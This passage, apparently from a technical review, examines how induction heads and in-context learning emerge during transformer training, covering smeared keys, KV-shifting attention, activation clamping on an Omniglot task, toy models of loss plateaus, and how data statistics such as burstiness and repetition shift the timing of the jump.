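A one-layer model with smeared keys still makes the jump, even though it has no earlier attention layer to read from. A jump in ICL therefore does not require a network to learn to pass information between layers, which is the rival explanation for the jump. That learning could still determine when the jump happens in an ordinary two-layer model, where the previous-token step has to come from the layer below.

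For the same reason, the jump can't be abrupt only because heads in two layers have to develop together. Something else must be able to make it abrupt, such as the need to learn matching and copying within one head, or the way many heads add up.

For large models, it remains possible that many kinds of cooperating heads form during the jump, and that above some size the others together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation. It can't be tested in small models, which have too few heads.

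### How much weight the result can bear

Olsson and colleagues grade each of their arguments by strength. For small models, they consider the smeared-key result medium evidence both that induction heads contribute to ICL and that they produce most of it. For large models, they consider it weak evidence for both claims. They consider the effect of deleting the heads strong evidence for both claims in small attention-only models.

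They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased ICL, meaning that a transformer with little else can make the jump. Larger models may also use other mechanisms, and the mechanism may change later in training even if the amount of ICL stays the same. Barez and colleagues cite some evidence of such a change, a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads turned into "function vector" heads. These heads pass on a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate, and they came to dominate ICL from worked examples.

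Barez and colleagues give the smeared-key experiment a stronger causal interpretation. They write that smearing, by "intervening on formation itself", tests whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop, which deleting a head can't show. They also say it showed how an architectural change can control when, and whether, a mechanism forms.

The claim about control is well supported for one-layer models and has some support for two-layer models. The claim about intervening on formation is too strong. Smearing makes induction heads easier to form, but from the first training step it also changes what every other head can do. If ICL then appears early, the cause may be the induction heads or the other heads.

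Barez and colleagues also compare the experiment to a forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor. But the smeared models trained separately from the beginning, so they could differ from their controls in many ways by the time of the jump. Researchers could run a real fork by training an ordinary model for 500 million tokens, copying it, and adding smearing to one copy with $s$ very close to 1. The two copies would make almost identical predictions at the fork, and any later difference would come from access to the previous token's key.

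### What else a smeared key can do

A head with smeared keys can attend to any token that follows a particular word, whether or not that word matches the current token. For example, the first Harry Potter book mentions "a firm called Grunnings". A head could learn to attend to whatever follows "called" and raise its probability throughout the rest of the text, because an unusual name is likely to come up again. This would improve predictions late in a text, so it would count as ICL, but it isn't induction. Smeared keys also help with words split into several tokens, because the key at each piece includes information about the piece before it.

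To separate induction from these other benefits, one could use the matched change suggested earlier, which mixes in the key of a different token, or shift the values instead of the keys. The table below shows what the final A in X A B C A would retrieve under different changes if the shifted key or value completely replaced the original.

| Change | Where the head attends | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
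| None | both As | A |
| Keys from one token back | B | B |
| Values from one token back | both As | X and C |
| Keys from two tokens back | C | C |
| Keys and values from one token back | B | A |

Shifting the keys alone by one token is the only change that retrieves the token after A. Shifting the values retrieves the token before each A, and taking keys from two tokens back retrieves the token two places after A.

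If induction heads produce the jump, a one-layer model with either of these changes should still not show it. If general access to nearby tokens is enough, the model should gain much of the same ICL. A partial gain would roughly show how much of the smeared-key result is due to something other than induction. Neither control is perfect, since a shifted value is useful for different things than a shifted key, so running both would be best.

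Another useful experiment would fix $s$ at several values instead of training it. Induction should become easier as $s$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the jump should come earlier. This would test the predicted order of the jumps across a whole series of runs, rather than only the direction of a single shift.

No published experiment seems to run any of these controls and measure when ICL appears. The closest evidence comes from a later architecture that mixes both keys and values.

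### KV-shifting attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, gave each head four trainable numbers:

$$k'_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad v'_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}.$$

The two key weights initially sum to 1, as do the two value weights, but training can change them freely and even make them negative. A single head of this kind can provably carry out an idealised version of induction exactly. The proof sets $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, which is the extreme case of the smeared key, with no mixing of values.

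Built-in mixing reduces the width that induction requires as well as the depth. In the matching construction for a standard two-layer model, the vectors are twice as wide because each position has to hold its own token and the previous one side by side.

Xu and colleagues then measured how quickly models learned induction. They generated sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens in which every repeated token was followed by the same token as before. A standard one-layer transformer had difficulty learning to predict the token that followed. A standard two-layer transformer learned to do this perfectly, and so did a one-layer transformer with KV shifting, which learned much faster with half as many parameters. Increasing the standard model to four layers did not make it learn faster, so extra size and depth are not a good substitute for the built-in step.

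This confirms the main smeared-key result, but on a task where induction is the only thing to learn, so it can't show how much of ICL on ordinary text is due to induction. It also suggests that one reason for the speed is that some heads' random starting weights happen to be close to the settings induction requires.

The same paper includes a control task in which models had to memorise which third token follows each of about 200 pairs of tokens. This requires using the previous token together with the current one, but not searching for an earlier match. KV shifting neither helped nor hurt at any of three model sizes. If it sped up learning in general, or made the previous token easier to use for any purpose, it should have helped here too, so the result supports a more specific effect on induction. However, a standard one-layer model can already learn such a task, so there may have been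 little left to improve.

Results from language models suggest that KV shifting has effects beyond induction. At a learning rate of 0.01, training broke down in all five runs of a standard 1.5-billion-parameter model but in none of the five with KV shifting. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixing neighbouring keys and values makes training smoother. Smoother training could make many abilities appear earlier, including ICL, for reasons not specific to induction.

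The finished models also used the mixing for more than induction. In a model with 2.9 billion parameters, the researchers compared the weights in 128 pairs of keys and values:

| | Key mostly from the current token | Key mostly from the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Value mostly from the current token | 50 | 17 |
| Value mostly from the previous token | 9 | 52 |

Most of the mixing that this model learned was not the kind that makes an induction head. Induction needs the previous token's key and the current token's value, and only 17 pairs had this combination. In 102 pairs, the key and the value came mostly from the same token. These counts don't measure how much each pair contributes to predictions, and a deep model can also form induction heads in the ordinary way.

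The model's test scores support the same conclusion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, KV shifting raised the score by 4.0 percentage points with no worked examples and by 3.6 points with five. If KV shifting mainly helped the model use examples in the context, the second gain should have been larger.

Xu and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models that shifted only the keys or only the values, and others that mixed in tokens from two or three places back. Removing either shift made the language-modelling loss worse, and reaching further back did not improve it. The values-only version is very close to the missing control for smeared keys, but the researchers compared the models by loss and did not track when induction or ICL appeared. The runs lasted 10 billion tokens, long enough to include the window in which the models of Olsson and colleagues made the jump, so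 measuring the ICL score on checkpoints from similar runs would do the test with fairly little compute.

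## What happens when part of the circuit is supplied from the start?

Smeared keys change what every head in the model can do, so they can't show which step of the induction mechanism delays the jump. Clamping lets Singh and colleagues supply only chosen steps. They compute some of the activations that a perfect induction head would produce and write them into the network at every training step. The idea comes from optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Earlier work mostly edited the activations of trained networks. Editing them during training changes what the rest of the network has to learn, and therefore how soon it can learn it.

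### A task that needs in-context learning

Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training sequence has five tokens: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a query image that matches one of the first two. For example, if A and B are images and 0 and 1 are labels, the correct output for A 0 B 1 A is 0. Every sequence pairs images with labels at random, so memorising a label for each image doesn't help. Most experiments used 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels, which gave 78,400 different training sequences.

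The model is a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and nothing between them. Early in training, its accuracy plateaus at about 50%. Random guessing among five labels would give 20%, so the model has learned to pick one of the two labels in the context, but not which of them is correct. Its loss on the plateau is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss then drops suddenly and accuracy rises to 99.99%. The model also does well on characters and label pairs it never saw in training. During the drop, heads in the second layer begin to attend to the correct label.

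### Five steps of the circuit

Singh and colleagues divide the induction mechanism into five steps. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they are:

1. At the token 0, a first-layer head attends to the token before it, A.
2. The head writes information about A into the residual stream at that position.
3. A second-layer head reads from the right parts of the stream. Its query comes from the current image, its keys from what the first layer wrote, and its values from the labels.
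4. The query from the final A matches the key at the token 0.
5. The head copies the label at that position, 0, to the output.

The first two steps make up the previous-token head, and the other three the induction head. The third step, which Singh and colleagues call routing, is easy to overlook. The stream in this model has 64 dimensions, and nothing determines in advance which of them the first layer will use to store the previous token, so the second layer has to learn which ones to read.

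The steps also form two larger operations, matching and copying. Matching finds the right position, using steps 1, 2 and 4 and the reading of queries and keys in step 3. Copying outputs the label found there, using step 5 and the reading of values in step 3.

### Why smooth parts can make an abrupt whole

A toy model shows how a mechanism with several parts can form suddenly. Singh and colleagues use three vectors, but single numbers are enough to see the effect. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for three parts of a mechanism, and suppose that the output is their product and should equal 1. The loss is

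$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2,$$

and if training follows its gradient, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc.$$

The rates for $b$ and $c$ have the same form, so each part learns at a speed that depends on the other two. If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of 0.01, because improving one part barely changes the product while the others are close to zero. Once all three reach 0.5, $a$ grows about 22 times as fast.

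Factors that start equal stay equal, so a single number $x$ describes all the unclamped ones. The table shows how long the product takes to reach one half.

| Factors clamped at 1 | Rate of change of the rest | Time from a start of 0.1 | Time from a start of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(1-x^3)\,x^2$ | 9.1 | 99 |
| one | $(1-x^2)\,x$ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| two | $1-x$ | 0.59 | 0.68 |

When no factor is clamped and the factors start at 0.1, the product takes 8.0 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.0 more to reach 0.9. When they start at 0.01, it takes 98 units to reach 0.1 and still only 2.0 more to reach 0.9. Smaller starting values lengthen the plateau but hardly affect how long the jump takes. With two factors clamped there is no plateau, because the last factor follows $x = 1 - 0.9e^{-t}$, which rises fastest at the beginning.

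The plateau exists because the point where all three factors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. If each factor moves from zero to a small value $\varepsilon$, the loss falls by about $\varepsilon^3$. If one moves to $-\varepsilon$ instead, the loss rises by about the same amount. With two factors the change would be about $\varepsilon^2$, which is ten times larger when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Plateaus therefore become longer as more parts have to develop together.

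The product model and the earlier example of a 100-token answer both involve multiplication, but supplying some of the parts has different effects in the two. In the 100-token example, accuracy on each token improves at its own pace, and only the score multiplies the results. Supplying 99 correct tokens would make the score rise smoothly, but the network would learn the last token no faster. In the product model, the parts slow each other down. Factor $a$ reaches 0.5 at time 8.1 in the ordinary run, but at time 0.59 when the other two factors are clamped. Clamping can therefore help to distinguish a thresholded readout from a mechanism whose parts depend on each other during learning.

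### Supplying one operation after another

For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues focused on the circuit that ends in head 3, the strongest head in the second layer. They give the lengths of the transitions in "iterations", but in their appendix they count training sequences, which the model processed in batches of 32.

| What they supplied | What the model had to learn | Loss curve |
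|---|---|---|
| nothing | all five steps | plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 sequences |
| step 1 | steps 2 to 5 | almost unchanged |
| steps 1 and 2 | reading from the stream, matching, copying | transition of about 75,000 sequences |
| the match operation | the copy operation | smooth fall |
| the copy operation | the match operation | short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 sequences |
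| steps 1 and 2 and the copy operation | reading queries and keys, matching | closer to a smooth fall |

Forcing a first-layer head to attend only to the previous token, which supplies step 1 of the circuit, barely changed the timing or shape of the transition. Forcing a different head, or several at once, also made little difference, but forcing all eight made learning much slower.

Supplying the whole first layer required running the network twice on each sequence. In the first run, the researchers gave the second layer the sequence with each token replaced by the one before it, except for the first token, which has no predecessor, and the query. For example, A 0 B 1 A became A A 0 B A. They recorded where the second-layer heads attended, then ran the second layer on the original sequence with that same attention, so that the heads would find positions by their previous tokens but copy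 the tokens actually there.

The match clamp put all of head 3's attention on the correct label. The copy clamp used head 3's attention scores for the two labels in the context as their output logits, and gave every other label a large negative logit.

### Three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits drive the transition. One is the first layer, which attends to the previous token and passes it on. Another, in the second layer, reads queries and keys from the right places and matches them. The third copies the label to the output. Researchers had already suspected that the first two mattered, but had often assumed that copying was easy. Adding more characters to the data slows down matching, while adding more labels slows down copying.

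There is good evidence that the parts depend on one another. The plateau in learning to copy disappears when matching is perfect from the start, and the model learns to match faster when copying is perfect. The main results held across five sets of random starting weights.

The evidence for exactly three parts is weaker. One clamp leaves only copying to learn and another leaves only second-layer matching, but none leaves only the first layer. The first layer's two steps could therefore still interact, though the weak effect of supplying step 1 suggests that attending to the previous token is not a major bottleneck. The researchers also judged smoothness by eye, and they describe the curve for second-layer matching only as "more exponential".

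Some clamps do more than supply a finished part. Normally, the first layer's output is added to the original token at each position, and the second layer has to separate the two. The first-layer clamp presents them separately, which makes the task easier. Singh and colleagues point this out and argue that it strengthens one of their conclusions, since the remaining steps must interact if a transition survives even on an easier task. However, it weakens another, because some of the drop from 200,000 sequences to 75,000 may come from the easier task. The copy clamp rules out the three labels that are not in the context, so the model starts at about 50% accuracy, which it would otherwise have to reach by training.

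The toy model matches these results only roughly. In the version with single numbers, clamping shortens the wait before the jump but not the jump itself, which takes between 2.0 and 2.2 units of time whether zero, one or two factors are clamped. In the transformer, the transition became shorter too.

A graded version of the match clamp avoids some of these problems. Singh and colleagues fixed one second-layer head's attention to the correct label at various strengths and left the other heads free. At full strength, the loss fell smoothly. The weaker the clamp, the slower the fall, until the usual plateau and jump returned when the head attended equally to both labels.

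The loss also fell smoothly when the head was clamped to attend only to the wrong label. The network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. Clamping an activation can therefore lead the rest of the network to a different solution, so fast learning under a clamp doesn't prove that the network would have used the same circuit on its own.

### Training with one head at a time

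All eight second-layer heads eventually behave like induction heads to some degree, although one is enough to solve the task. To find out whether the others help, Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but went through the transition later than the full network.

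The extra heads therefore affect when the jump happens, but the model doesn't need them to learn the task. Extra products also speed up the toy model. When every factor starts at 0.1, the sum of eight three-factor products reaches one half at time 8.3, compared with 9.1 for a single product. Real heads also have different starting weights, so having eight gives a network a better chance of including one that learns quickly. Head 3 was the fastest to learn alone and the first to emerge in the full network. But head 1, the second to emerge in the full network, was the third slowest alone. With head 3 and any one other head active, learning was nearly as fast as with all eight.

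Because of this redundancy, deleting single heads from the finished network could wrongly suggest that none of them matters much. Removing any head except head 3 made almost no difference. Removing head 3 still left accuracy at about 98%, since the weaker heads could together do almost everything that it did. But when Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head and removed the rest, head 3 alone achieved about 98%, head 2 achieved 75% and head 5 about 65%.

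This is a case of overdetermination. Deletion shows whether the finished network can do the task without a given head, and single-head training shows whether that head can learn the task. Neither measures how much the head contributed to the timing of the original jump. To measure that, one would remove only that head throughout training and see how much later the jump occurs.

### Why frozen weights can give a different answer

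An easier way to supply the first layer would be to copy its weights from a finished network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that learning speed depended heavily on which network the weights came from. They trained three networks from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and all three learned the task. They then restarted from the first seed, froze the first layer at the final weights from one of the three networks, and trained the rest. The network learned much faster with first-layer weights from the same seed than with those from either of the other two.

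All three first layers could carry out steps 1 and 2, but each stored the previous token in different directions of the residual stream. The second layer's initial weights suited one set of directions better than the others. Freezing the first layer therefore supplied a working part of the circuit, but also affected how easily the rest of the network could use it.

The toy model has a simple version of this mismatch. The product is 1 if all three factors are 1, but also if $a$ and $b$ are both $-1$ and $c$ is 1. Suppose $b$ starts at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.09. If we freeze $a$ at 1, the product reaches one half at time 2.3. If we freeze $a$ at $-1$, which would be equally good in a finished network, the product gets there only at time 5.3, because $b$ or $c$ first has to change sign.

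Freezing a part's weights also doesn't necessarily fix what the part does. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze all the query and key weights in standard transformers at their random starting values. The models still learned to look up the value paired with a key, reaching 97% accuracy on a task that usually requires induction heads. They could do this because queries and keys also depend on the vectors that enter each layer, which training could still change. When the researchers instead fixed the attention patterns at random values, so that attention no longer depended on the input, accuracy dropped to 11%. An experimenter who froze the query and key weights and still saw induction heads form could wrongly conclude that the heads don't need learned attention.

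Transplanted weights can still be informative if the rest of the network can adapt to them. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a similar image task with 12,800 characters, where a network trained from scratch stayed on a long plateau. They then froze the second layer and the output weights at values from an earlier run on different data. The network in that run had ended up relying on memorised links between characters and labels, using the context only to narrow down the choice of label. With these weights frozen, training the first layer quickly produced in-context learning (ICL).

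Whether the weights helped also depended on the stage of training they came from. In a stricter test, the second-layer weights came from a run on data that in-context learning could not solve. Weights taken roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences into that run helped, but weights from its beginning or end didn't. By the end, the second layer had probably become too specialised in the strategy it had learned for that data. Training one part of a network for longer therefore doesn't always make it more useful to the rest, even when the two tasks share much of the same circuit.

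### The order in which the parts develop

Freezing can also withhold a part of the circuit. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) did this with a simplified two-layer transformer in *Birth of a Transformer*. The training sequences imitated the letter patterns of Shakespeare, except that each sequence had a few "trigger" characters, each always followed by a particular character chosen for that sequence. The model could predict the characters that followed the triggers only from the context.

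The researchers trained only three matrices and kept most of the model at random values throughout. The first matrix controlled attention to the previous token, the second controlled matching in the second layer, and the third controlled copying to the output. In some runs, the researchers froze one or two of these matrices until step 300.

While the copy matrix was frozen, the attention matrices learned nothing useful. The copy matrix could learn alone, even when attention was spread almost evenly over the context, because once a trigger has appeared, the correct character is always somewhere in the context. But the model's predictions were poor until it also learned to attend to the right position. Matching was easier to learn before previous-token attention than after it, although learning them together seemed to work best.

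*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that its minimal model follows the same order, learning copying first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to $N$, the number of item-label pairs in the context, while the times for the other two grow in proportion to $N^2$.

This order helps explain the 50% plateau in the Omniglot task. A model that copies evenly from the whole context puts equal probability on the two labels there, which is better than guessing among all five. The order also means that the factors in the toy model shouldn't start equal, because copying is of some use without the other parts and so gets an early boost that they don't. Supplying perfect copying from the start still shortened the transition considerably, so a model on the plateau must still have something to learn about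 copying.

### Are progress measures only correlational?

Singh and colleagues compared clamping with progress measures, which researchers compute on the checkpoints of an ordinary training run. To measure copying, they gave head 3 perfect attention at each checkpoint and recorded the loss, so the remaining error came from imperfect copying. This measure correctly indicated that copying develops sooner than the other steps, but it still showed a sudden transition. When they clamped matching throughout training, the loss fell smoothly.

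Editing a checkpoint is an intervention, and it shows what that checkpoint would do with perfect attention. But the edit doesn't affect training, so it can't show whether slow progress in one part of the circuit delayed the others. Progress measures have been called "correlational" for this reason.

The criticism is right about the causes of timing, but it understates what the measures show. In the toy model, $a$ is only 0.2 at time 5 in an ordinary run, and then it rises quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped, $a$ is already 0.994 at time 5. The clamped run shows how quickly $a$ could have developed with perfect $b$ and $c$. But the ordinary run is the one people want to explain, and its sudden rise is real, even though $a$ can be learned smoothly in other circumstances.

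The two methods are most useful together. If copying had developed at the same pace in both kinds of run, the plateau might have hidden steady progress in copying because measured performance improved only after copying passed a threshold. But copying develops sooner and more smoothly when matching is perfect, so the state of the other parts must affect how copying is learned. Evidence about abruptness still has to come from ordinary runs, as it did for grokking.

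Clamping also requires more work in advance, since researchers have to understand a circuit well enough to supply perfect versions of its parts. Singh and colleagues estimate that each step of clamped training takes about three times as much compute as evaluating a progress measure, because the network has to learn as well as run. Clamping may still use less compute in total if the clamped network learns quickly.

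### Why did perfect attention to the previous token do so little?

Smeared keys were enough for a one-layer model to go through the abrupt transition. A perfect previous-token attention pattern seems to provide much the same thing, yet it hardly changed the training curve on Omniglot. In trained two-layer language models, exact attention to the previous token could also nearly replace the previous-token head.

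The results differ partly because the attention clamp supplies less than smearing does. A head that attends to the previous token still has to learn to write that token into the stream, and the second layer has to learn where to read it. Smeared keys put the previous token's key directly into the attention calculation, in the same form as any other key, which covers steps 1 and 2 and much of step 3. The clamp closest to smearing is therefore the one that supplied the whole first layer, and it did have a large effect. In the finished language models, the other steps were already in place, so the head lacked only the attention pattern.

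The length of the context probably matters as well. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, consider an untrained first-layer head that attends evenly to every token so far. It gives half of its attention to A at the first label, and a quarter each to A, 0, B and 1 at the second. A search for A therefore finds twice as much of it at the first label as at the second, and a search for B finds it only at the second. In principle, even this crude pattern is enough to tell the labels apart, so perfect attention adds little. But at the thousandth token of an ordinary text, the same head would give the previous token only 0.1% of its attention.

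This explanation is consistent with the theory behind the minimal model, in which matching develops slowly because the signal from an untrained first layer shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Supplying previous-token attention should therefore save more training time in longer contexts. Researchers could test this by repeating the attention clamp with 2, 8 and 32 image-label pairs. If the clamp still had little effect with 32 pairs, context length would not explain its weakness.

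Learning the attention pattern can account for most of a plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 numbers, where most of the answers are the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their final values from an earlier run and trained the rest from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Fixing the embeddings and output weights, or the layer that processes each position after attention, did not remove it. Because the query and key weights were kept with the embeddings they had been trained with, this experiment also avoided much of the mismatch between seeds.

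In the sum task, multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, without holding it fixed, made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn later. Since the jump moved in both directions as predicted, this is fairly strong evidence that learning where to attend determines the length of the plateau in this task. The weak effect of previous-token attention in the Omniglot model is consistent with this, because the attention pattern in the sum task picks out the numbers needed for the answer. That makes it more like the second-layer match than the previous-token step, and supplying that match also removed the plateau in the Omniglot model.

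Fixing attention patterns is also practical in language models. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed the patterns of a quarter of the heads in a 124-million-parameter model halfway through training to save computation. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.77%. They chose heads whose attention varied little between inputs, and these tended to attend broadly instead of to the most recent tokens. To test the induction transition, researchers could instead fix one or two first-layer heads on the previous token from the first training step and track the ICL score. Comparing short and long training texts would show whether fixing these heads matters more when the previous token is harder to find.

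## How do the statistics of the data move the jump?

Clamping changes what happens inside the network, but researchers can also keep the network the same and change its training data, for example by making some items rarer or repeating others more often. Such a change can affect whether a network learns an ability at all and when it does. These two effects are easy to confuse, as in the grokking runs that stopped too soon, and they can go in opposite directions. For example, a larger variety of images makes one transformer more likely to learn from its context but makes another take longer to do so.

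### Whether a network learns from its context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked why language models acquire in-context learning (ICL) when nobody designs their training for it. They suspected that the statistics of text were the cause. Words come in bursts, so a name that is rare in general may occur ten times on one page. Most words are rare, and many have several meanings.

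They tested this idea on the Omniglot characters that Singh and colleagues later used, but each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either find the label in the context or rely on *in-weights learning*, which means storing the labels in its weights. Each sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs. So did one other character, which kept the network from succeeding by choosing the most common label. In the remaining sequences the characters were random, so the context rarely helped.

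Two tests measured the strategies separately. The test for ICL used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so guessing between the two labels was right 50% of the time. The test for in-weights learning used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, where guessing was right about once in 1,600 attempts.

A larger share of bursty sequences led to more ICL and less in-weights learning. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and adding rotated and mirrored versions strengthened this effect. ICL also increased when each character had several possible labels. Networks became good at both strategies only when some characters were much more common than others, with frequencies roughly proportional to 1/rank, as in many natural languages. These networks memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones.

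These results are mainly evidence about *whether* a network learns from context. Most of the changes make memorisation harder or less useful, so they shift the balance between memorisation and in-context learning without showing how fast either would develop alone. The result can also depend on when the network is tested, because in some runs in-context learning appeared and then declined as in-weights learning grew.

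### More characters and more labels

In the task of Singh and colleagues, memorising labels is useless, so it does not compete with the context-based solution. Changing the data can only make the context-based solution easier or harder to learn. Increasing either the number of characters or the number of labels delayed the jump.

The delay alone is weak evidence about the mechanism, because almost any harder task takes longer to learn. More varied data might also slow down learning in general. With $C$ characters and $L$ labels, the training set contains $1.6\,C(C-1)\,L(L-1)$ different sequences, which is 78,400 for 50 characters and 5 labels. Doubling the characters raises this number to 316,800, and doubling the labels instead raises it to 352,800. Either change makes the data at least four times as varied. If variety caused the delay, both changes should slow the same parts of the circuit.

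Clamping showed that they slow different parts:

| Supplied by clamping | Left to learn | Effect of more characters | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | later jump | later jump |
| first layer | matching and copying | slower | slower |
| first layer and copying | matching | slower | little change |
| first layer and matching | copying | little change | slower |

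This pattern is much stronger evidence than the delay, because a general slowdown would affect matching and copying alike. The pattern also makes sense, since a network needs more precise matching to tell more images apart and more precise copying to output one of many labels.

However, the clamps partly produce the "little change" results. A head whose attention is fixed on the correct label hardly needs the images, and the copy clamp leaves only two options however many labels exist. The slowdowns are more informative because the clamps didn't guarantee them. More characters might also slow the first layer, which no clamp isolated. The main pattern held for most random starting weights, although some ordinary runs learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

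### Finding one token among many

A theory of how data affect timing should also predict the size of the delay. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues derived such predictions for a simple task in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025). The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has to learn this function and learn to attend only to the last position. Its attention is evenly spread at first, so the relevant vector gets a share of only $1/T$.

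Under some simplifying assumptions, two quantities describe the training. One is $w$, which measures how much of the function the model has learned. The other is $g$, the gap between the attention score of the relevant vector and the scores of the rest. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1+g), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{T\sqrt{d}},$$

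where $r$ is the number of times the relevant vector appears in the sequence. At first $w$ grows like $\lambda t$ but $g$ only like $(\lambda t)^2/2$. Attention can't improve until the model has learned something about the function, and after that each helps the other. The parts of the product model in the clamping experiments depended on each other in a similar way.

The time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is about

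$$t = \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{2r}\,\ln\frac{2\varepsilon T\sqrt{d}}{r}.$$

Ignoring the slowly changing logarithm, the plateau should double in length when the sequence is twice as long or the vectors have four times as many dimensions. It should halve when the relevant vector appears twice.

Zucchet and colleagues compared this with simulations of the simple model and with real transformers. The table gives each quantity's exponent in the formula for plateau length.

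| Setting | Sequence length | Dimension | Repeats in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Simple model | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.99 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.80 | 1.29 | −0.80 |

The fits assume that length and repetition have equal and opposite powers, so the last column isn't independent evidence. The theory is almost exact for the model it describes. For the transformer, it predicts the direction of each effect correctly but not the size. Doubling the dimension should lengthen the plateau by about 40%, but the plateau more than doubled. The power law fitted to the transformer's results still explains 99.5% of the variation in the logarithm of plateau length, but this close fit isn't evidence for the predicted powers.

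The powers also depend on the training method. In a one-layer transformer, the power for sequence length was 1.07 with plain gradient descent, which is close to the training method the theory assumes. It was 0.57 with Adam, which is more commonly used and adjusts the update size separately for each weight.

They then trained four-layer transformers on associative recall, where the context lists pairs of tokens and the model must give the partner of a final query token. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. The time to the jump grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs therefore made the wait almost five times as long.

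Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the first power is so high because two attention patterns have to develop together, and each adds to the power. This agrees fairly well with the minimal model of induction heads, where the corresponding power is 2. The vocabulary effect probably combines the two effects that Singh and colleagues separated. Both members of a pair come from the same vocabulary, so enlarging it makes both matching and copying harder.

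### Faster learning through repetition

In associative recall, repetition in the training data made the jump happen earlier, even when the test sequences contained no repetition. Repeating the relevant pair within the context made learning up to four times as fast. Drawing the query more often from the same two tokens throughout the training set made it up to twice as fast.

Favouring some tokens also helps the network learn the others, though the reason is less obvious. In the simple model, the network quickly learns what to do with a frequent vector. Attending to the right position then reduces the loss, and better attention speeds up learning for every other vector. If the relevant vector is the favoured one with probability $p$, the theory predicts that the plateau shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$. With 256 dimensions, this factor is 1.8 at $p = 0.1$ and 8 at $p = 0.5$.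 Transformers also learned the simple task faster with this kind of repetition, but no power law described their results well.

Too much repetition led networks to solutions that didn't generalise. If the relevant pair appears several times in the context, a network can succeed by choosing the most frequent value, but this fails when nothing repeats. Some networks trained with heavy repetition began to do better on the repetition-free test only late in training, much as in grokking. Repetition can therefore make the jump come earlier on the training data but delay or prevent it on the repetition-free test.

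### Induction heads in language models

The most direct evidence from ordinary text comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. At 30 checkpoints they measured how strongly each head attended to the right token in a repeated random sequence. They then fitted three straight lines to the strongest head's curve, for the initial plateau, the rise and the level part afterwards, so that they could measure when the rise began separately from how steep it was.

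To vary repetition, they divided the text into chunks of 64 tokens and changed the share of chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the rise steeper and the final heads stronger, but didn't clearly change when the rise began. The correlation between repetition and when the rise began was −0.64, so more repetition may lead to an earlier start, but with only a handful of runs this could easily be chance. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

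This result may conflict less than it seems to with the fourfold speed-up in associative recall. Zucchet and colleagues timed how long a network took to reach a set accuracy, which depends on how fast accuracy rises as well as when it starts rising. Suppose two accuracy curves both start rising from 0% at step 1,000, one by 10 percentage points per 100 steps and the other by 5. They reach 50% at steps 1,500 and 2,000. A researcher who measured when the rise starts would report no shift in timing, while one who measured when accuracy reaches 50% would report a delay of 500 steps.

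Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all, using artificial text based on the token pairs in web text. They varied how often a token had already occurred in the context (*frequency*) and, when it had, how often the same token followed it again (*reliability*). Heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability 90%, but not when the values were swapped. Both texts have the same number of repeated pairs, since $0.1 \times 0.9$ is 9% either way, but in the second text an induction head would usually copy the wrong token.

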